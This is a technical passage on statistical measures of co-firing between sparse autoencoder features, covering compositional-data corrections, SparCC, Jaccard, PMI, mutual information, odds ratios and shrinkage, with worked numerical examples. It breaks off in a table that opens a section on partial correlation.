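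*FLAME-MoE* (2025) defines the co-activation score from one expert to another as the share of the first expert's tokens on which the router also selects the second. Because the router selects exactly $k$ experts for each token, each expert's scores must sum to $k-1$. The paper finds that most pairs have low scores, which it interprets as a sign of independence, while the highest score in a layer reaches 0.70. In a router that selects two of eight experts, one score of 0.70 leaves 0.30 for the other six, an average of 0.05, whereas independent experts would score 0.25. Some of the low scores therefore follow from the fixed count and are weak evidence of whether the experts have learned different things.

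Very frequent features make the effect larger in autoencoders too. If features would be independent without the fixed count, imposing it creates a phi of approximately

$$\phi_{AB}\approx-\frac{\sqrt{v_A\,v_B}}{V},\qquad v_j=p_j(1-p_j),\qquad V=\sum_j v_j.$$

The fixed total creates stronger negative correlations between features with higher variance. For $k=50$ and two features that each fire on a tenth of tokens in an otherwise sparse dictionary, phi is about −0.0018, thirty times the average for equal features. This correlation is weak, but in a large sample, a test that ignores the fixed count would show a significant negative association. In 10 million tokens, the two features would fire together about 1,600 fewer times than the 100,000 expected if they were independent, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations.

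The assumption of equal firing rates can also fail for a whole dictionary. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines a TopK autoencoder in which 99.3% of features fired at least occasionally in a million tokens, but about 75% fell below a stricter threshold for use. If a quarter of the features received all the selections, the average negative correlation among them would be about four times as large as an estimate based on the full dictionary size.

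Rescaling activations to a fixed sum has a larger effect, because one strong feature can then make up most of the total. Friedman and Alm measure this dominance by the effective number of parts, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Fifty equal parts have an effective number of 50. If one part makes up half the total and the other 49 divide the rest equally, the effective number is only 14. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and Alm recommend at least 50 effective parts before using ordinary correlation. A token with 50 active features reaches this number only if all its activations are equal. The rule applies only loosely to features, because the active features change from token to token, whereas the same few bacteria often dominate many samples.

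Dividing by the total also leaves every zero at zero, so it cannot change which rare features co-fire. It does change their magnitudes on the tokens where they co-fire. Both activations are then divided by the same total, as in Pearson's example, and can rise and fall together for that reason alone. Features that are active on most tokens are more prone to such spurious correlations, since they can behave like species D, E and F.

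Many feature datasets are not compositional. JumpReLU and plain ReLU autoencoders fix neither the number of active features nor the sum of their activations. With BatchTopK, the number of active features varies widely between tokens, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a range from one to more than 80. A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active features but not the sum of their activations. Its raw magnitudes are not compositional in Lovell and colleagues' sense, because doubling every activation changes the reconstructed vector.

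No published work appears to measure how much a fixed total distorts associations between sparse autoencoder features. The closest measurement concerns attention heads, which a language model uses to draw on other tokens. Each head distributes weights that sum to 1, often with most of the weight on the first token. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, took 50,000 sets of three heads from each of ten models and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. They then removed the dominant token and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. This changed 17% to 47% of the answers, depending on the model and the similarity measure. The percentage was lowest for an image model in which the dominant position received little weight, and highest for two Llama models in which it received most of the weight. Attention weights are not sparse in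 the way features are, so these percentages do not apply to features, but they show that a dominant part of a fixed total can distort comparisons inside a neural network.

### Log-ratios

The statistician John Aitchison developed the standard remedy in the 1980s. If $a_i$ is the absolute amount of part $i$ and $s$ is the total, its share is $x_i=a_i/s$. Dividing one share by another cancels the total, so $x_i/x_j=a_i/a_j$. Aitchison measured association by how much the logarithm of this ratio varies between samples:

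$$t_{ij}=\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right).$$

If two parts always occur in the same proportion, $t_{ij}$ is zero. For E and F, the ratio is 1, 5/6, 6/5 and 1 in the four samples, and $t$ is 0.0166 for both the counts and the shares. It also stays the same when other species are added or removed. Pearson correlation lacks this property, which Aitchison called subcompositional coherence. When Lovell and colleagues removed the ten most abundant mRNAs and recomputed the shares, the correlations among the remaining mRNAs changed.

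The weakness of $t_{ij}$ is that it has no natural scale. Writing $\omega_i^2$ for the variance of $\log a_i$ and $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between $\log a_i$ and $\log a_j$,

$$t_{ij}=\omega_i^2+\omega_j^2-2\rho_{ij}\,\omega_i\,\omega_j.$$

The log counts of E and F each have a variance of 0.0083, so this value of $t$ corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of zero. If the variances were ten times as large, the same $t$ would correspond to a correlation of 0.9. An analyst who has only the shares does not know the variances, and so cannot determine $\rho$ from $t$.

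Lovell and colleagues therefore divide $t$ by the variance of one of the two logs. They call the result phi, although it has nothing to do with the phi coefficient. They also mention a symmetric version, which Erb and Notredame (2016), in *How should we measure proportionality on relative gene expression data?*, prefer:

$$\rho_p(x,y)=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log(x/y))}{\operatorname{Var}(\log x)+\operatorname{Var}(\log y)}=\frac{2r}{\beta+1/\beta}.$$

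Here $r$ is the correlation between $\log x$ and $\log y$, and $\beta$ is the ratio of their standard deviations. The measure $\rho_p$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are exactly proportional and −1 if they are inversely proportional. It is stricter than correlation, since it is only 0.8 when the logs are perfectly correlated but one has twice the standard deviation of the other. Most pairs in the yeast data had strongly correlated absolute amounts, but only 424 of about 4.5 million pairs met Lovell and colleagues' threshold for strong proportionality.

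The separate variances in the denominator still depend on the total. To put all pairs on the same scale, Lovell and colleagues first apply the centred log-ratio transformation, which divides each part by the geometric mean $g$ of all the parts in the sample:

$$\operatorname{clr}(x_i)=\log\frac{x_i}{g(\mathbf{x})}.$$

This brings back part of the original problem, because a part that varies widely also moves the geometric mean. E and F are unrelated, but after this transformation their $\rho_p$ is 0.78. If D ranged over a factor of 100 instead of three, their $\rho_p$ would be 0.986. Erb and Notredame derive this spurious proportionality mathematically and recommend dividing by a part whose absolute amount stays constant, if the analyst knows of one. Having more parts also reduces the problem. If D were one of 100 species, its contribution to the variance of each transformed value would fall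 from 0.034 to 0.00003. Quinn, Richardson and colleagues (2017), whose *propr* software implements three measures of proportionality, consider it an open question which one is best.

A measure that handles the fixed total correctly is not always the most useful one for a given task. Papamichalis and Ruane removed the 20% of attention heads that seemed most redundant within their layers and recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error. For Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 15 to 45 when they chose the heads by a log-ratio distance that leaves out the dominant token, and to 617 when they used a standard distance between the full distributions. For GPT-2, the standard distance did better, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71, compared with 449 for the log-ratio distance.

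### SparCC

Friedman and Alm's method, SparCC, tries to recover the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between log absolute amounts. The equation for $t_{ij}$ provides one known value per pair of species, but there is one unknown correlation per pair and one unknown variance per species, so $m$ species leave $m$ more unknowns than equations. To make up for the missing equations, SparCC assumes that there are many species and that most pairs are only weakly correlated, so that each species' correlations with the others average out near zero.

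1. Estimate each species' share in each sample, replacing zeros with small positive values.
2. Compute $t_{ij}$ for every pair.
3. Add up the values for each species, $t_i=\sum_{j\neq i}t_{ij}$, and neglect the correlation terms, which gives $t_i\approx(m-1)\,\omega_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\omega_j^2$.
4. Solve these $m$ equations for the $m$ variances. With $T=\sum_i t_i$, the solution is $\omega_i^2=\dfrac{1}{m-2}\left(t_i-\dfrac{T}{2(m-1)}\right)$.
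5. Insert the variances into the original equation to obtain
$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\omega_i^2+\omega_j^2-t_{ij}}{2\,\omega_i\,\omega_j}.$$
6. If the strongest correlation exceeds a chosen threshold, exclude that pair from the sums in step 3 and estimate everything again. Stop when no new pair exceeds the threshold or only three species remain.

Friedman and Alm repeated the procedure 100 times with different random estimates of the shares and took the median of each correlation. SparCC needs at least four species, because with only three, any values of $t_{ij}$ are consistent with zero correlation between every pair. It can also return correlations beyond ±1, which indicates that step 6 has excluded too many pairs.

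A simple case shows what happens if the second assumption fails. Suppose all the variances are equal and every species has the same average correlation $\bar\rho$ with the others. Before the exclusions in step 6, SparCC then estimates

$$\hat\rho_{ij}=\frac{\rho_{ij}-\bar\rho}{1-\bar\rho}.$$

If the average true correlation between pairs is 0.1, SparCC estimates a correlation of −0.11 for an unrelated pair and 0.44 for a pair whose true correlation is 0.5. It therefore measures how much more correlated two species are than the average pair. Lovell and colleagues object that SparCC's assumption amounts to expecting a constant absolute total, which would exclude data like theirs, where most mRNAs rise and fall together.

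The assumption of many parts has firmer support. Cao, Lin and Li (2016), in *Large Covariance Estimation for Compositional Data via Composition-Adjusted Thresholding*, proved that with $m$ parts, the covariances of centred log-ratios differ from those of the log absolute amounts by at most $3/m$ times the largest row sum of absolute covariances. With 16,384 parts and a row sum equal to 50 times one part's variance, the error is below 1% of that variance. SPIEC-EASI, which estimates direct links using a form of partial correlation, also relies on the two sets of covariances being approximately equal.

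SparCC was much more accurate than Pearson correlation in Friedman and Alm's own simulations. But Coenen and Weitz (2018) found that SparCC failed to recover known interactions between simulated viruses and microbes (*Limitations of Correlation-Based Inference in Complex Virus-Microbe Communities*).

### Logarithms of mostly silent features

All these methods take logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Lovell and colleagues left out every mRNA with any zero measurements. Doing the same with sparsely active features would leave almost nothing to analyse. The usual alternative is to add a small constant $c$ to every value.

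Suppose features have an activation of 1 when they fire and $c$ is 0.001. The logarithm is then about −6.9 on a silent token and about 0 on an active one. This only relabels the on/off data, so the correlation between the logs of A and B is again the phi coefficient, 0.156. The log-ratio of two features departs from zero only on tokens where exactly one of them fires. If $q$ is the share of such tokens, the log-ratio variance is

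$$t_{AB}=L^2\left[q-(p_A-p_B)^2\right],\qquad L=\log\frac{1+c}{c}.$$

For two rare features, $q$ is close to zero whether or not they are related, even though a log-ratio variance close to zero is supposed to indicate proportionality. The table compares three pairs of features in a sample of 1,000,000 tokens. Its last column gives $\rho_p$ after the centred log-ratio transformation, for a dictionary of 16,384 features in which the number of active features per token has a standard deviation of 20.

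| Pair | Firings | Co-firings | Log-ratio variance | $\rho_p$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 1,000 and 10,000 | 500 | 0.473 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated features with the same rates | 1,000 and 10,000 | 10 | 0.520 | 0.00 |
| Two features that never co-fire | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

By either measure, the two features that never fire together look far more proportional than A and B, which fire together fifty times as often as chance predicts. The log-ratio variance is low for the first pair because both features are inactive on 999,998 tokens. Dividing by the separate variances does not fix this, because the transformation subtracts the average log of all features on the token, which rises slightly when more features are active. For a feature that fires only once, this shared variation is larger than the feature's own variance.

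In a TopK autoencoder with constant activation strengths, the average log is the same on every token. The transformation therefore leaves every correlation unchanged, including the small negative ones that the fixed number of active features creates.

The size of the constant is arbitrary. Reducing $c$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies every log-ratio variance in the table by four. If activations vary in strength, the constant also determines how much weight the zeros get. On the log scale, the step from 0 to 1 is three times as large as the step from 1 to 10 when $c$ is 0.001, and six times as large when $c$ is 0.000001.

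Friedman and Alm recognized that adding the same constant to every count can make rare species look correlated, because their estimated shares then vary with the number of sequences in the sample. SparCC therefore draws the shares at random from a range consistent with the counts. This still assumes that every species is present in every sample, and Friedman and Alm advise leaving out very rare species. Activations are not counts, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* points out that a zero in a TopK autoencoder can also mean that competing features had higher scores.

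Log-ratios work better where every part is positive. Before a router selects experts, each expert has a probability above zero, and the log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between the experts' scores. The same holds for attention. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) shows that the centred log-ratio of an attention weight equals the head's score for that token minus the head's average score. Papamichalis and Ruane did not need to replace zeros in their language models, because they compared heads only on tokens that every head could attend to.

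For a TopK autoencoder, an analyst can remove the fixed count without taking logarithms by applying a fixed threshold for each feature to the scores the encoder computes before selection. Whether a feature counts as active then no longer depends on the other features' scores. The resulting on/off data describe which features the encoder detected, and these can differ from the features the autoencoder used in its reconstruction.

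## Jaccard, mutual information and odds ratios on the same pair

On/off data doesn't require taking the logarithm of a silent feature, and four counts describe a pair completely. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, notes that the 2×2 table of these counts has three degrees of freedom and that the firing rates take up two of them. That leaves one number to describe the association, so if two pairs have the same firing rates, every score that separates attraction from avoidance ranks them the same way, by their number of co-firings. The scores disagree when the two pairs have different firing rates, which is the usual case.

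The table gives each score for A and B, then the highest value possible at their firing rates, which occurs when A fires only where B does. The last column is for two rarer features, P and Q, which each fire on 100 of the 1,000,000 tokens and co-fire once. Chance alone produces millions of such pairs in a large dictionary. Scores in nats use natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Score | A and B | A firing only with B | P and Q |
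|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi coefficient | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Phi divided by its maximum | 0.49 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Jaccard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Dice | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Pointwise mutual information (nats) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Normalized pointwise mutual information | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 0.000004 |
| Mutual information / geometric mean of entropies | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
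| Log odds ratio | 4.6 | infinite | 4.6 |

The log odds ratio is the same for A and B, which fire together 500 times, as for P and Q, which fire together once and could easily do so by chance. Pointwise mutual information is higher for P and Q than for A and B. The Jaccard index for P and Q is a tenth of that for A and B.

### Jaccard, Dice and overlap

Three of the scores compare the co-firing count with the number of firings and never use the tokens on which both features are silent:

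$$J=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}},\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2\,n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{n_{AB}}{\min(n_A,n_B)}.$$

The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. For A and B this is 500 out of 10,500. Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, and the choice between them matters only for thresholds and averages. The overlap coefficient, which ecologists call the Simpson index, is the share of the rarer feature's firings that coincide with the other feature. It is high whenever the rarer feature fires only where the other does, but it ignores how often the two would coincide by chance.

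Dividing phi by its maximum, a correction that gives the same result as Cole's coefficient for positive links, subtracts this chance level. If B is the busier feature, the result is

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi_{\max}}=\frac{\text{overlap}-p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

For rare features, $p_B$ is close to zero, so the corrected phi nearly equals the overlap coefficient. The corrected phi is 1 for every nested pair, whether B fires twice as often as A or a thousand times as often, so it cannot distinguish a near-duplicate from a narrow feature inside a very general one.

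Jaccard has a different problem, which is that its chance level depends on the firing rates. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved that the expected value for independent features is

$$E[J]=\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A+p_B-p_A\,p_B}.$$

A Jaccard index of 0.048 can indicate strong attraction, no association or avoidance, depending on how often the features fire. For A and B, the index expected by chance is 0.0009, so 0.048 is about fifty times that value. For two features that each fire on one token in eleven, 0.048 is the index expected by chance. For two features that each fire on one token in five, it means that they co-fire less than half as often as chance predicts.

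In *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (2022), Mainali, Slud and colleagues argue against Jaccard mainly because it depends on prevalence. Mainali had preferred Jaccard to phi in a 2017 study of skin bacteria. They show that a Jaccard index of 0.6 can indicate either strong attraction or strong avoidance. If two species each occur at 80 of 100 sites, they must share at least 60. When they share exactly 60, they avoid each other as much as possible, and their Jaccard index is 60/100, or 0.6. Two species that each occur at 20 of the 100 sites and share 15 also score 0.6, although chance predicts only 4 shared sites. Mainali and colleagues conclude that this dependence on prevalence makes Jaccard, Dice and overlap uninterpretable in comparisons.

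That conclusion is too strong for rare features counted token by token. If neither feature fires on more than 1% of tokens, the expected Jaccard index is at most 0.005, and any higher value indicates a positive association. The index is ambiguous again for larger units of text. In blocks of 256 tokens, the expected index for A and B is 0.22 if they fire at random. Chung and colleagues subtract the expected value to get a centred index, which is positive for attraction and negative for avoidance.

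When one feature fires ten times as often as the other, Jaccard cannot exceed 0.1, and centring does not remove this limit. The limit makes Jaccard misleading as a measure of dependence but useful for finding features that do the same job, because such features should have similar firing rates.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of observed over expected co-firing:

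$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_A\,p_B}.$$

For A and B, PMI is log 50, or 3.9 nats. Because $p_{AB}$ cannot exceed either firing rate, PMI cannot exceed $-\log p_B$, where B is again the feature that fires more often. This limit is higher when both features are rarer. Two features that each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, have a PMI of 13.8 nats.

Rewarding rarity, as PMI does, is reasonable when an analyst has one pair of events in mind. Williams takes the idea of a "suspicious coincidence" from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who held that events must be rare for their coincidence to be suspicious, and that a single occurrence is significant if they are rare enough. But an analyst who searches billions of pairs will find many single coincidences between rare features, and PMI ranks them at the top.

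Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) divides PMI by $-\log p_{AB}$. The score is 1 if the features fire only together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never co-fire. For A and B it is 3.91/7.60, or 0.51. If A fired only with B, the score would be $\log p_B/\log p_A$, or 0.67, so NPMI penalizes nesting less than phi or Jaccard does. NPMI can still be high on thin evidence, since two features whose few firings all coincide score 1.

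Another variant, PMI², replaces $p_{AB}$ with its square, giving $\log\left(p_{AB}^2/(p_A\,p_B)\right)$. This is twice the logarithm of the cosine similarity, so PMI² ranks pairs exactly as cosine does and, for rare features with a positive link, almost exactly as phi does. It therefore favours pairs with similar firing rates, rather than rare pairs as PMI does.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, compared association scores by ranking picture labels in the Open Images collection by the difference between each label's association with "man" and with "woman". The top 100 labels by PMI² and by Dice had only seven in common. PMI and PMI² had all 100 in common because the label's own frequency cancels when its "man" and "woman" scores are subtracted, so both differences depend on the same ratio. An analyst of features would normally rank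 scores of single pairs, where the frequency doesn't cancel and PMI and PMI² can disagree widely.

Aka and colleagues judged NPMI the most useful score because it picked up biases in both common and rare labels. They had no verified list of biased labels, so their judgement does not rest on a measured error rate.

### Mutual information

PMI uses only the cell in which both features fire. Mutual information averages the same logarithm over all four cells, weighted by their probabilities:

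$$I(A;B)=\sum_{i,j\in\{0,1\}}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}.$$

The mutual information between A and B is 0.0016 nats, the sum of four terms: 0.00196 from tokens where both are active, −0.00034 from those where only A is, −0.00048 from those where only B is, and 0.00049 from those where neither is. *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences* (2012) warns that weighting by probability causes serious problems with rare events, and that mutual information, like other measures of strength, does not show how reliable an association is.

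The entropy of a feature is the average uncertainty about whether it is on or off, and mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two features' entropies. A's entropy is 0.0079 nats and B's is 0.056, so even a perfect predictor of A would score only 0.0079. Dividing the mutual information by A's entropy shows that knowing B removes 21% of the uncertainty about A, while dividing by B's shows that knowing A removes only 3% of the uncertainty about B. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two entropies gives 0.08, and dividing by the joint entropy gives 0.03. Williams lists several divisors in use, including the joint entropy, so a paper that reports "normalized mutual information" has to state which one it used.

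Mutual information has no sign. If two features with the rates of A and B never fired together, they would score 0.00001 nats, the same as if they fired together about 27 times instead of the expected 10. For features this rare, a high score always indicates attraction, because even complete avoidance yields so little information. At low scores, the analyst needs the sign of the covariance to distinguish attraction from avoidance.

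Mutual information detects nonlinear relations, and researchers often choose it for that reason, but this is an advantage only if the activations keep their magnitudes. The association between two on/off variables has just one degree of freedom, so their mutual information is zero exactly when phi is zero.

For weak links, there is a simple relation between the two. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability of a cell under independence. Each of the four observed probabilities differs from $q_{ij}$ by the same amount, plus or minus the covariance $D=p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B$. If $D$ is small compared with every $q_{ij}$, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

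$$I\approx\frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{D^2}{q_{ij}}=\frac{D^2}{2\,p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}=\frac{\phi^2}{2}.$$

"Weak" here means every cell is close to its expected value, a much stricter condition than a small phi. If A and B co-fired 12 times instead of 10, half of phi squared would be within about 7% of the true mutual information. With 500 co-firings, half of phi squared is 0.012, more than seven times the mutual information of 0.0016. So ranking strongly linked rare features by mutual information is not the same as ranking them by phi squared.

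### Odds ratios

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. When A is active, B is on for 500 tokens and off for 500, so its odds are 1. When A is silent, B's odds are 9,500 to 989,500, or 0.0096. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.0096, or 104, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. Exchanging A and B gives the same result, because

$$\lambda=\frac{n_{AB}\,n_{00}}{n_{A\text{ only}}\;n_{B\text{ only}}},$$

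where $n_{00}$ is the number of tokens on which both are silent. A log odds ratio of zero means independence, and reversing one feature's on and off states changes only the sign.

The argument for the odds ratio is that it stays the same when an outside change makes one event more or less common. Williams illustrates this with a table of smallpox data from Sheffield, in which 88% of people had been vaccinated. Adjusting the table to a vaccination rate of 50%, while keeping the death rates within each group fixed, lowers the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying from 2.3 to 0.87 bits and nearly doubles the mutual information. The odds ratio doesn't change, and the vaccine works equally well in both tables. Williams cites the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, who argued in 1963 that every measure of association should be a function of the odds ratio.

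The next table keeps the odds ratio at 16, a value that Williams also uses, and makes both features rarer.

| Firing rate of each feature | Observed / expected co-firing | NPMI | Jaccard | Phi | Mutual information (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.060 |
| 1% | 12.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1% | 15.5 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.00003 |

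PMI, the logarithm of the second column, rises from 0.68 to 3.96 bits. Phi, Jaccard and mutual information fall towards zero, and NPMI falls by half, so the normalization more than offsets PMI's bias towards rare pairs. None of these changes is an error. In the last row, each feature is about 16 times as likely to fire when the other does, but it still stays silent 98% of the times the other fires. Such features influence or predict each other noticeably but are far from duplicates.

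The odds ratio also depends on how much of the sample is text in which neither feature could fire. If an analyst adds nine million such tokens to the sample of A and B, the odds ratio rises from 104 to 1,052 and its logarithm from 4.6 to 7.0. PMI also rises, by 2.3 nats, while Jaccard and overlap do not change and phi barely does. Adding novels to the corpus would therefore make two features that respond only to program code look more strongly linked by odds ratio or PMI. The odds ratio is attractive because it stays constant when A or B becomes more or less frequent and the effect of one on the other is unchanged, but it can still shift when the mixture of texts changes.

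### The affinity index

Mainali and colleagues propose the log odds ratio, under the name affinity, as a replacement for Jaccard and similar indices. In their model, species B occupies a site with probability $p_1$ if species A is present and $p_2$ if it is absent, and affinity is

$$\alpha=\log\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}.$$

They then treat the number of sites $N$ and both species' totals, $m_A$ and $m_B$, as fixed. Under these conditions, the probability of $k$ shared sites depends on $p_1$ and $p_2$ only through $\alpha$:

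$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{m_A}{k}\binom{N-m_A}{m_B-k}\,e^{\alpha k}}{\sum_j\binom{m_A}{j}\binom{N-m_A}{m_B-j}\,e^{\alpha j}}.$$

The binomial coefficients count the ways the two species can share exactly $k$ sites, and the factor $e^{\alpha k}$ makes large overlaps more likely when $\alpha$ is positive. When $\alpha=0$, the formula reduces to the hypergeometric distribution, the standard model of chance overlap. The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes the observed overlap most probable, which is also the value at which the model's average overlap equals the observed one.

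With reasonably large counts, the affinity hardly differs from the ordinary log odds ratio. In *CooccurrenceAffinity*, which describes their R software, Mainali and Slud (2025) give an example with 150 sites, species totals of 50 and 70, and 35 shared sites. The affinity is 1.456, and the log odds ratio calculated directly from the four counts is 1.466. For A and B, both are about 4.6.

Unlike Jaccard, affinity centres on zero for unrelated pairs whatever their prevalence, and its sign separates attraction from avoidance. In *Simple null model analysis subsumes a new species co-occurrence index* (2022), the biologists Ulrich, Gotelli and colleagues disputed that this is an advance, concluding that older indices perform equally well if the analyst compares them with a suitable null model. Mainali and colleagues had tested one such correction, a Jaccard index standardized by its mean and standard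 deviation under chance, and found that equal distances above and below zero did not represent equally strong links. A standardized score also grows with the amount of data. For A and B, it would be 156 in one million tokens and about 490 in ten million, with no change in how the features relate.

### Empty cells and small counts

The more damaging objection concerns cells with a count of zero. The most likely $\alpha$ is minus infinity if two species never occur together, and plus infinity if one occurs only where the other does. Ulrich, Sfenthourakis and colleagues (2023), in *Null model analyses are not adequate to summarise strong associations*, point out that 83% of pairs had tied or fully nested occurrences in Mainali and Slud's own analysis of a well-known collection of species tables. Affinity had a proper estimate for only the remaining 17%, and the other pairs received an arbitrary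 value of plus or minus $\log(2N^2)$.

Mainali and Slud reply that an infinite estimate is "a feature of extremely inconclusive data, not a faulty method of estimation". They are right that the data are compatible with any sufficiently large $\alpha$, but when most pairs have infinite estimates, the index cannot rank those pairs. Infinite estimates would be even more common for rare features than for species. Two unrelated features with the firing rates of P and Q have a 99% chance of never co-firing in a million tokens, so nearly all such pairs would have an affinity of minus infinity.

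The software also causes a problem at the high end of the scale because it caps all estimates at about 10 for numerical reasons. In a million tokens, $\log(2N^2)$ is 28, so the cap takes effect first, and it also affects pairs with no empty cell. Two features that each fire 1,000 times reach a log odds ratio of 10 when they share about 81% of their firings. Pairs with more overlap, up to exact duplicates, would all get the same score, and these are the pairs that matter to an analyst looking for near-copies. The ordinary log odds ratio has no such cap and is usable as long as no cell is empty.

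An odds ratio can be unreliable even when all four counts are nonzero. P and Q have an odds ratio of 102 because they fired together once, which is a hundred times the expected 0.01. The calculation is correct but based on almost no evidence. Without that one co-firing, the odds ratio would be 0 and its logarithm minus infinity.

Ulrich and colleagues also object that affinity assumes one particular null model, in which every site is equally likely to host a species. Real sites differ in how many species they can support. Documents of unequal length likewise differ in how many features they can contain, so affinity computed on them would show attraction between unrelated features. Tokens also differ in how many features are active, but less so.

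### Shrinkage and intervals

One way to handle small counts is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards "no association", more strongly when there is less evidence. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes a simple form of smoothing for words, adding a constant between 0.1 and 3 to every count. This does little for very rare features. If two features each fire only once, at the same time, adding 1 to each of the four cells lowers their PMI only from 13.8 to 12.3.

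A better method comes from the monitoring of drug side effects, where analysts compare the reported number of cases for each drug and reaction with an expected number. Williams describes the version that William DuMouchel published in 1999. It starts from the belief that most ratios of observed to expected counts are near 1 and a few are much larger, and updates this belief with the data for each pair. In a simplified form with a single gamma distribution as the starting belief, the estimated ratio is

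$$\frac{n_{AB}+k}{E+k},$$

where $E$ is the expected number of co-firings and $k$ sets the strength of the pull towards 1. With $k=1$, A and B go from a ratio of 50 to 45.5, while P and Q go from 100 to 2. The formula also handles absences sensibly. Zero co-firings give a ratio of 0.09 if the expected number was 10, and 0.99 if it was 0.01.

Newbury, in *Bayesian Estimation of Cooccurrence Affinity with Dyadic Regression*, applies the same idea to affinity, using a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 3. In simulations with 30 sites, the shrunken estimates were closer to the true affinity than the original ones whenever either species was rare or very common, and about equally accurate when both occupied half of the sites. Newbury also criticizes the fixed value of $\log(2N^2)$ because a species found with its partner at its only site gets the same value as one found with its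 partner at all five of its sites.

The width of the bell curve matters a great deal for features. With a standard deviation of 3, odds ratios of 20 are ordinary, and the log odds ratio of P and Q would fall only from 4.6 to about 4.0. With a standard deviation of 1, it would fall to about 1.0, while the log odds ratio of A and B would stay at 4.6. The narrower curve is more realistic for a dictionary where nearly all pairs are unrelated, and an analyst could estimate its width from the pairs.

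Confidence intervals report the uncertainty of an estimate without changing it. The 95% interval for the log odds ratio runs from 4.5 to 4.8 for A and B, and from about 0.9 to 6.4 for P and Q. Mainali and Slud's software offers four kinds of interval. They recommend midP and midQ for exploratory work because these intervals contain the true value close to the stated 95% of the time. For nested pairs they advise a one-sided interval. A feature that fires once, together with B, then has a lower limit of about 1.6, compared with 4.1 for a feature that fires three times, always with B. Both estimates are infinite, so only the lower limits can rank the two features.

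The interval for P and Q excludes zero, but that is weak evidence when the pair was picked from billions. Chance produces millions of similar pairs, and their intervals would exclude zero too.

### Choosing a score for the question

To find near-duplicates, an analyst needs a score that is high only if both features fire on nearly the same tokens. Jaccard, Dice and phi all have this property, and their low ceilings for unequal firing rates are an advantage here. Overlap and corrected phi are unsuitable because they also give a nested pair the top score.

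To tell whether one feature is nested in another, the analyst needs both the share of A's tokens on which B is active and the share of B's tokens on which A is active. A symmetric score merges them into one number. If the first share is close to one and the second is small, A is probably a special case of B. The analyst should compare the first share with B's overall firing rate, which is the share expected by chance, and use the lower limit of a one-sided interval to filter out features that have fired only a few times.

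The ratio of observed to expected counts is the natural starting point for finding surprising co-firing, provided it is shrunk or replaced by the lower end of its interval. NPMI is a workable substitute for features that co-fire many times. Jiang and colleagues used it to find unexpected pairs in sets of documents, with a threshold of 0.6 in one test, and reserved Jaccard for comparing whole documents. At that threshold, A and B would not count as linked, even though they co-fire fifty times as often as chance predicts.

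Mutual exclusion is the hardest relation to establish. According to the textbook appendix, negative PMI is unreliable without an enormous corpus, so language researchers commonly replace negative values with zero, which discards any evidence of avoidance. Whether avoidance can be detected depends on the expected number of co-firings. If A and B had never co-fired, against an expected 10, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for their log odds ratio would be about −1.2, which is clear evidence of avoidance. For two features as rare as P and Q, the upper limit after zero co-firings is about 5.7, so the data would be compatible even with a strong attraction. It would take about 300 million tokens for their expected count to reach three, at which point zero co-firings would be unlikely by chance.

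## Partial correlation and direct links

The scores described so far use data on only two features, so they can't show whether a third factor explains an association. The usual remedy is partial correlation, which measures the correlation that remains between two variables after subtracting the part of each that other variables can predict.

### A common cause in three features

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for program code, one for brackets and one for semicolons. A bracket and a semicolon are different tokens, so we count blocks of text here instead of tokens.

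| | Bracket and semicolon | Bracket only | Semicolon only | Neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code active | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Code silent | 18 | 882 | 162 | 7,938 | 9,000 |
| All blocks | 318 | 1,182 | 362 | 8,138 | 10,000 |

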